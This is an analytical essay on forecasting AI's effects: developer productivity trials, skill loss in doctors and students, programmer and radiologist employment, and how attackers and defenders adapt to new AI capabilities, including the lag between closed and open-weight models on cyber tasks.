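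An experiment can miss most of a real effect if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 60 percent on the other three, which is 21.5 percent overall. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 5 percent, even with careful randomization. The estimate will also be too low if the developers who benefit most refuse to take part. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved.

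The result is only probably a lower bound, because the experiment had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would also hide part of AI's benefit. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running had trouble saying how long a task had taken, and some developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR also thinks that its pay cut, from $150 an hour to $50, contributed to the refusals along with adaptation.

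Becker and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper that developers who rely heavily on AI might be less likely to take part, and by the second experiment this was the main obstacle. This makes it hard for forecasters to learn the effect of long use, because people are most willing to work without a tool when it is new and they have not yet adapted to it. Once they have adapted, the people who would be most informative to study are the least willing to give it up.

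To get around this, METR has considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive experiments, or assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join. Records of people's normal work avoid the issue because nobody has to give up AI. In its *Notes*, METR tries to put an upper bound on productivity gains using 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with a coding agent.

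METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot in which every participant used AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave each of them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compared two models, not AI with no AI, on a single task over eight hours. It can help forecast what the next model will add for people who already use AI, but not how a user changes over a year.

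### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a perfect measure of time saved would not show how much more people achieve, because AI changes what they choose to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

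AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week analyzing data. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The researcher now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40, which is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is only as useful as 10 hours of the old analysis, the week's work is 1.25 times as valuable as before. A forecaster who multiplied the researcher's output by three would be far too optimistic. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports a similar gap between the code that developers write with AI and the software they release.

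The survey also suggests that people expect the benefits to grow. By the same measure of value, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The increase reflects better models as well as practice, new habits and errors of memory. METR warns that the answers may be too high, because the developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show how accurate their forecasts were.

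The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value because employers receive much of the benefit, but it is consistent with the developers' reluctance to work without them.

### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The first direct evidence from medicine came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centers performed without such a system after they had begun using one.

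In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, puts the relative fall at about 21 percent and notes that the association remained after adjustment for other factors. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

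A fall of this size would matter for patients, because missed adenomas can develop into cancer. But the researchers compared past records from before and after the AI's introduction, without randomly assigning doctors or examinations to use it, so the patients, the season or some other change at the centers could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The fall was larger in centers that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, which surprised Budzyń and colleagues, because a center with an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

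A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The last phase resembles Google's post-period, but the trial had no second group of doctors who never had the AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

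| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the others. The less experienced group's rise to 36.3 percent in the last phase largely reflects which doctors did the examinations. Those with the highest detection rates did most of them, while some of the others did only a few, so the group's figure would have risen to about 36 percent even if every doctor had kept the same rate as before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the less experienced doctors to learn something lasting from the AI, but after accounting for differences between doctors, the trial found no significant gain or loss.

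A modest loss of skill would be consistent with both the Polish and the Norwegian results. Both studies report an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI with the odds before. A ratio below 1 means that doctors found fewer. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.8 lies within both intervals, and for those Norwegian doctors it would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28 to about 24 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

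The doctors' situations also differed. In Poland, doctors used AI routinely, and the researchers looked at the examinations done without it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether in the last phase. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may look less carefully in the meantime, but may return to their old habits once they know it is gone. If so, part of what looks like lost skill is reduced attention, which could recover much faster. Neither study followed doctors through years of daily use, so a forecast of deskilling by 2030 would go far beyond the evidence.

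### Students who practice with AI

Students can fail to learn a skill in the first place, and this can happen much faster than a doctor loses one. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Some practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without revealing answers, and the rest with only their books and notes.

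Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the book group during practice but 17 percent lower on the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher during practice and about the same as the book group on the exam. Anyone who looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both chatbots greatly improved learning. The harm appeared within a single session, so testing students without the tool mattered more here than waiting longer. Like users in METR's first experiment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot misjudged its effect and did not think they had learned less.

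A forecast of how an AI tutor will affect a school also depends on how many students use it. The average effect of offering a tutor is roughly the share of students who use it times the effect on those who do. If a tenth of a class uses a tutor and gains 0.2 standard deviations, the class average rises by only 0.02, which few trials could detect. Such a trial would be weak evidence about the tutor's effect on regular users, but better evidence of what happens when a school offers a tutor and lets students decide whether to use it.

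A ministry forecasting the effect of giving every school an AI tutor for three years would have to predict how many students would still use it after the first months. It would also have to predict whether students would let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves, as Bastani's students seem to have done with the ordinary chatbot. To check the forecast, the ministry would need to hold an exam without the tutor at the end of each year.

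## How do employers, workers and markets adjust, and how fast?

An AI tool's effect on jobs depends on how customers, employers and users react to it. Their reactions will determine whether AI coding assistants cut the need for programmers by 30 percent, as claimed.

Suppose AI reduces the labor in each unit of software by 30 percent, and the price of software falls by 30 percent as well. The effect on employment then depends on the *elasticity of demand*, a measure of how strongly customers respond to a price. At an elasticity of 1, they buy just enough extra to keep their total spending the same. At a higher elasticity they spend more in total after a price cut, and at a lower one they spend less. For an elasticity e, and with everything expressed as a multiple of its starting level,

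software sold = 0.7⁻ᵉ

programmers employed = 0.7 × 0.7⁻ᵉ = 0.7¹⁻ᵉ

| Elasticity of demand | Software sold | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | no change |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

Demand often responds more to lower prices as time passes. A clinic with a fixed budget may buy no extra software in the month that prices fall, but over several years it could replace its paper forms and commission programs that used to be too expensive. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 after one year and 1.5 after six, employment is 16 percent below its starting level at one year and 20 percent above it at six, so a forecast of decline that was right at first would later be wrong.

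To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation assumes that programmers' labor is the only cost of software, that AI itself is free, and that wages stay the same. It also treats all programmers as interchangeable, assumes that AI improves only once, and ignores any growth in demand that would have happened anyway.

The assumption that prices fall in step with labor is doubtful, at least at first. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with 20 or more employees for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but they did not expect any significant fall in their own selling prices. If software firms passed on only half of the saving, so that prices fell by 15 percent, programmer employment would drop by 11 percent instead of rising by 20, even at an elasticity of 1.5. Competitors may force prices down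 later, so jobs could disappear at first and come back afterwards, even if customers' elasticity never changed.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

Radiologists, who interpret medical images, became the standard example of an occupation that AI would take over. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. According to The New Republic, he thought it "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would outperform radiologists, though he said it might take ten. The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI could do from his advice about training. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on hospitals, patients and regulators.

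The prediction came partly true. CheXNet, a 2017 model that Mousa describes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine, the Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes tools that flag abnormalities, measure tumors and move urgent scans up the queue, and some that now produce a preliminary interpretation. In a Swedish randomized trial of breast screening that covered about 106,000 women, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists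 without it. But most models look for a single condition in one type of image, and Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital.

Hinton's advice has held up much less well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from a year earlier, and employers were advertising 7,469 openings in May 2026. Mousa's slightly earlier figures show pay rising by more than 48 percent since 2015, or roughly a tenth after inflation. Since headcount, pay and vacancies all rose, employers must have wanted more radiologists than they could find.

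One explanation is that hospitals could not hand over the reading of scans to software. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and malpractice policies often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. A third possibility is that people want more scans when scans get faster. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. Hospitals across North America were making the same change then, yet Mousa reports no layoffs, and American use of imaging per insured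 patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. An aging population and wider insurance coverage have also raised demand, so faster scans do not explain all of the growth.

These explanations can be combined in a rough calculation. If reading takes 36 percent of a radiologist's time and AI removes 44 percent of that, the radiologist saves about 16 percent of the working week. Now let the number of scans rise by 25 percent, as caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, and let the rest of the work grow with it. Hospitals would need 0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05 times as many radiologists as before. But many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. If reading took up 90 percent of their time, the same assumptions would leave hospitals needing about 25 percent fewer of them. (The 44 percent is probably too high for American clinics. Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read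 each mammogram, while American screening usually has one.)

Limited use of AI is enough to explain the past ten years. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 percent of radiologists used any AI in their practice, and most of the tools they used assisted with a small subset of scans. The other explanations can't be properly tested until AI reads scans by itself. A change in Medicare's payment rules could bring that about much faster than a radiologist could retrain. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports physician Wendie Berg's warning that autonomous AI could greatly change breast radiologists' pay, because employers now base it mainly on how much work the radiologists do. Hinton said in 2023 that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, and later explained that he had meant only image analysis.

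His forecast may have deterred some medical students, who told researchers that AI put them off radiology. Health Imaging's *Concerns about the future of AI are deterring students from pursuing radiology* describes a survey in which 23 percent of 532 medical students would not consider diagnostic radiology because of emerging technologies such as AI. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports another, in which one in six American students said that fears about AI had stopped them from making radiology their first choice.

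The share of graduating American medical students who applied to radiology had already fallen to 3.8 percent by 2015, before Hinton made his forecast. That was a 25-year low, according to the company Marit Health. By 2023 the share had risen to 5.9 percent, Radiology Business reports. Applicant numbers fell in 2026, while programs offered a record 1,478 places (Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026)), but one year's drop is weak evidence about a ten-year-old forecast.

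Hinton's forecast may not have reduced the supply of radiologists, even though it deterred some students, because more people apply than programs can train. In 2025, programs offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. AuntMinnie counts 1,759 applicants just for the places that start in the second year after medical school. If one student chose surgery instead, another applicant could take the place, so the forecast may have changed who became a radiologist more than how many people did.

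### Why gains can arrive late

An employer that adopts AI may have to reorganize before it gets much benefit. Measured productivity can dip after a major new technology arrives and rise later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) named the *productivity J-curve*. During the dip, firms invest in training, new procedures and redesigned jobs, which official statistics mostly do not count as output.

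A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce $20 million worth of services a year. It buys an AI system and assigns 10 employees to spend two years redesigning its procedures. The other 90 work 4 percent faster, so annual output falls to $18.7 million, or 6 percent less per employee. In the third year, all 100 return to their usual work, and the new procedures raise output 20 percent above its original level, to $24 million. A researcher who studied only the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. One who studied only the third year would make the opposite mistake and overstate the gain, because they would leave out the two years of work by 10 employees that made it possible.

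*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Ten months later, in April 2026, the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first started using AI, and grew further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing.

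The company's record matches the rising part of the J-curve better than the dip, since output never fell. The gain did not grow steadily with time. For the average AI user, it was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine, so the amount of use may matter more than the number of months. The researchers' cautious estimate of AI's effect is about 1.46 times. The company's output doubled partly because everyone's output rose in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of that general rise came from AI. They also could not assign AI at random, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less. The 12 percent jump may help explain why short studies, including METR's trials, can disagree with longer ones.

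The extra code had to go through reviewers. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company responded by automating much of the review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but the reversal rate would not reveal slower harm, such as engineers no longer understanding their own program.

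Across the wider industry, much of the extra code has not yet become finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier who had not yet adopted the same tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But developers with all three kinds of tool worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.

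Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the code coming in and the human effort at each stage, so one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified example has a single stage with that elasticity, where code and human effort matter equally at the start. If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

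Anyone forecasting programmers' jobs therefore has to choose the unit of software carefully. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits needs 64 percent less labor per commit, while one who publishes 1.3 times as many releases needs only 23 percent less labor per release. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and prices fall in proportion to the labor needed, employment would fall by 40 percent in a forecast based on commits and by 12 percent in one based on releases.

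Even counts of software releases may overstate AI's effect. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, in which case use should catch up later.

### Young workers in four countries

Experienced workers can keep their jobs even as it becomes harder for beginners to enter the occupation. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suspects this is happening in medical imaging, because AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners once learned from. Jones gives no data for this, but payroll records for other occupations suggest a similar pattern.

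*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll data covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and older workers had no comparable gap.

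Critics attacked the first version of the study in 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The revised study largely answers that objection. When it compares occupations with similar exposure to interest rates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI stays at 18 percentage points. Education is a more serious problem, because comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap to 9 points. That may be because graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, or because AI does the kind of work graduates do. The occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern, not estimating what AI caused.

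Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. In October 2026, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. They ruled out average effects larger than about 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release.

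The findings differ partly because the studies cover different groups of workers. In the American data, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent gap among young workers in exposed occupations therefore amounts to at most about 1 percent of total employment, which a study of all workers could easily miss. The French findings of lower youth hiring and an unchanged total headcount are compatible with the American ones.

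The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with others that had not. This avoids attributing to AI everything that has happened to exposed occupations since 2022, but adopters may differ from other firms in ways that hide or exaggerate the effect. The design also misses anything that affects both groups, such as an employer without AI that stops hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them. Comparing exposed occupations with others, as the American study does, captures that reaction, but researchers may mistake a slump in technology or finance for an effect of AI. The Canadian finding about jobs with little exposure points to this risk.

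A fall in hiring also takes time to have its full effect on the number of people employed. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff who each stay for four years, so that it hires 25 a year. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, it will have 95 juniors after one year and 80 after four. A study of headcount after one year would find only a quarter of the eventual 20% fall, while a study of hiring would find a 20% fall immediately. The Danish results, which stop in 2024, are equally consistent with a small early effect that grew later and with no effect at all. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

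### When every applicant has the same tool

AI can greatly improve one job applicant's chances without helping applicants as a group. Suppose ten equally good people apply for one job, so each has a 10 percent chance, and a well-written cover letter doubles a person's chance relative to each of the others. If one applicant gets an AI tool that writes such letters, that person's chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18 percent, and everyone else's falls to 9 percent. Once all ten have the tool, each person's chance is 10 percent again. An experiment that gave the tool to one applicant in ten would find a large benefit, but a forecast that multiplied this benefit by ten would be badly wrong.

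Employers' reactions on a large online labor platform further reduced the value of cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, 2025) found that freelancers with access to an AI letter-writing tool wrote letters that fitted the job better and got more callbacks. After the platform introduced the tool, however, the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a callback fell by 51 percent, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories now that a good letter was no longer a sign of effort.

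Good applicants can lose when employers learn less from written applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) modeled a freelance market in which employers can no longer learn anything about ability from written applications. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often than when letters were informative, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These are estimates from a model fitted to data from before and after language models, and real employers could find other ways to identify good applicants, such as paid trials. Employers would take longer to do that than applicants take to start using AI, so the harm to able applicants might be greatest in the years before employers adapt.

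### Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and organizations change slowly even when technology does not. They cite electrification, which did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around electricity. They restated their case with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, after another year of rapid progress. The three call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still argue that how quickly its effects appear will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

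Others think AI will shorten the delay. A factory owner had to install motors and wiring, while a firm can start using a new model over the internet on the day of its release. AI can also do some of the reorganizing, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, which suggests that customers are at least buying AI quickly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and thinks work on governance and safety is too urgent to wait.

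French firms' survey answers support both sides. Genre and Parpais found that 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which is very fast adoption compared with electricity. But only 31 percent of the firms that used it had seen productivity gains, and 38 percent of all firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using it more. The 67 percent figure is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mostly about what happens after a firm buys the tool.

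The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI can take over the human tasks that delay the rest. If agents learn to review and release software as well as they write it, the gap between commits and releases should shrink within a few years. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its code review to AI in ten months, which supports those who expect faster adjustment. But its managers could make that change themselves. A hospital that wants AI to make the final reading of a scan needs Medicare and its malpractice insurer to agree, and ten years of better models had not persuaded them. Delays should be much shorter where one firm can decide alone than where lawmakers, insurers or professional bodies also have to act.

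## How do attackers and defenders adapt to new AI capabilities?

Misuse of AI is harder to forecast than ordinary use because attackers want defenses to fail. Insurers and regulators may slow AI's spread in hospitals, but they are not trying to make it misread scans. If a translation tool gets 1 percent of sentences wrong this month, it will probably get about 1 percent wrong next month, because its users don't look for sentences it can't handle. A fraud filter's 99 percent success rate is much less likely to last, because fraudsters profit from finding what it misses.

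In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave an early formal account of the problem by treating spam filtering as a game. The filter's owner gains when the filter sorts messages correctly and loses heavily when it blocks a legitimate one. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but each change made to disguise the message reduces that gain, so a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything.

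Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list.

| | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, before spammers react | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, after spammers react | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the reaction | 93 | 0 |

Someone who tested the ordinary filter on old mail would have predicted that it would catch 80 percent of spam, but it caught none once the simulated spammers reacted.

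The last row is too encouraging, because the new filter knew exactly how the spammers would alter their messages. In a version of the game with a different kind of disguise, even the anticipating filter missed 164 messages. When both sides kept adapting, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Methods that help a filter keep up with ordinary changes, such as new slang, do not solve the problem, because they treat each change as independent of the filter. As with the filters and ride-hailing platforms described earlier, the outcome also depends on which side updates faster.

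### The adaptation window

Attackers usually get a new AI capability later than its developer does. Defenders can prepare during the *adaptation window*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should plan around it, because they cannot keep a dangerous capability away from attackers forever. Training the best model gets more expensive over time, but matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A government can track the few companies at the frontier, but a rule for everyone who could reach a fixed level of ability would cover more people each year, eventually including people with gaming laptops.

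Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time to prepare. Developers can delay wide release, for example by keeping a new model private for some months. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that defenders can start work before any model has them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for using that time. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to change the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and addresses the other three. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use rarer, *defense* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage when it does. Against AI-written scam messages, a company could make contact details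 harder to find, train employees to recognize the messages, and plan how to recover from a theft.

An invented example shows how much such measures can change a forecast. Suppose criminals send 1,000 scam messages a month to the firms in a region, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The firms lose $1 million a month. If AI lets the criminals send five times as many messages, a fixed-behavior forecast puts the losses at $5 million. Now suppose that avoidance reduces the messages from 5,000 to 4,000, defense halves the success rate to 1 percent, and remedy cuts the average loss to $30,000. The losses are then

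4,000 × 0.01 × $30,000 = $1.2 million

The $5 million forecast was right about what AI would let criminals do, but it was still more than four times the actual losses. Criminals can adapt too, and if they bring the success rate back up to 2 percent, the losses double to $2.4 million.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place, measure whether it works, and start again. They call a society's ability to do this its *resilience*. They warn that knowing about a danger is not enough, since it took decades to act on the evidence that smoking is harmful.

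### How long is the window?

In cybersecurity, the window is about half a year. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The release of an open-weight model reasonably marks the end of the window, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it.

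The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag in July. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an open-weight model released in June 2026 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so these tests probably underestimate them slightly. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there may not carry over to well-protected ones.

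AISI's figures support Toner's point about falling costs. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices.

Using the lag to forecast assumes that it will last. AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. So far the assumption has worked well. Adding four to seven months to the June release of Claude Mythos 5 would have predicted an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights came out in November matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

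The lag for general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days in early December, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for early 2026. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters should measure the lag for the specific danger they care about.

Defenders may not get to use the whole window. Bernardi and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards or steal the model itself. Defenders also need access to the leading models to test their own systems with them. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organizations to prepare. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes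 this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such capabilities from attackers.

Six months is long enough to install updates and train staff, but it may be far too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. Toner concedes that the window might not be enough, especially if several threats arrive together or if someone discovers how to make models that are already available much better at hacking.

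### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made it much easier to find *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker could use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 were recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

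If attackers keep exploiting 1.4 percent of recorded flaws while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit a flaw recorded in October. But the number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to the damage, since one flaw in a popular program can affect more people than a hundred in obscure ones.

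Some software maintainers have not fixed flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that AI has found. A critical review of it by VulnCheck, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in November 2026, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of these had fixes, though the share should grow as maintainers work through recent reports. Microsoft, which has far more staff than most software projects, fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security. That was more than in any earlier full year.

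More searching can help either attackers or defenders, depending on how much both sides do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment on both sides may favor attackers at first and defenders later. They called this *offensive-then-defensive scaling* and found it in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks.

A hypothetical program with 100 flaws illustrates their reasoning about software. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. If defenders immediately fix everything they find, attackers are left with an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If defenders fix only half of what they find, the average is 100 × p × (1 − p/2).

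| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 |

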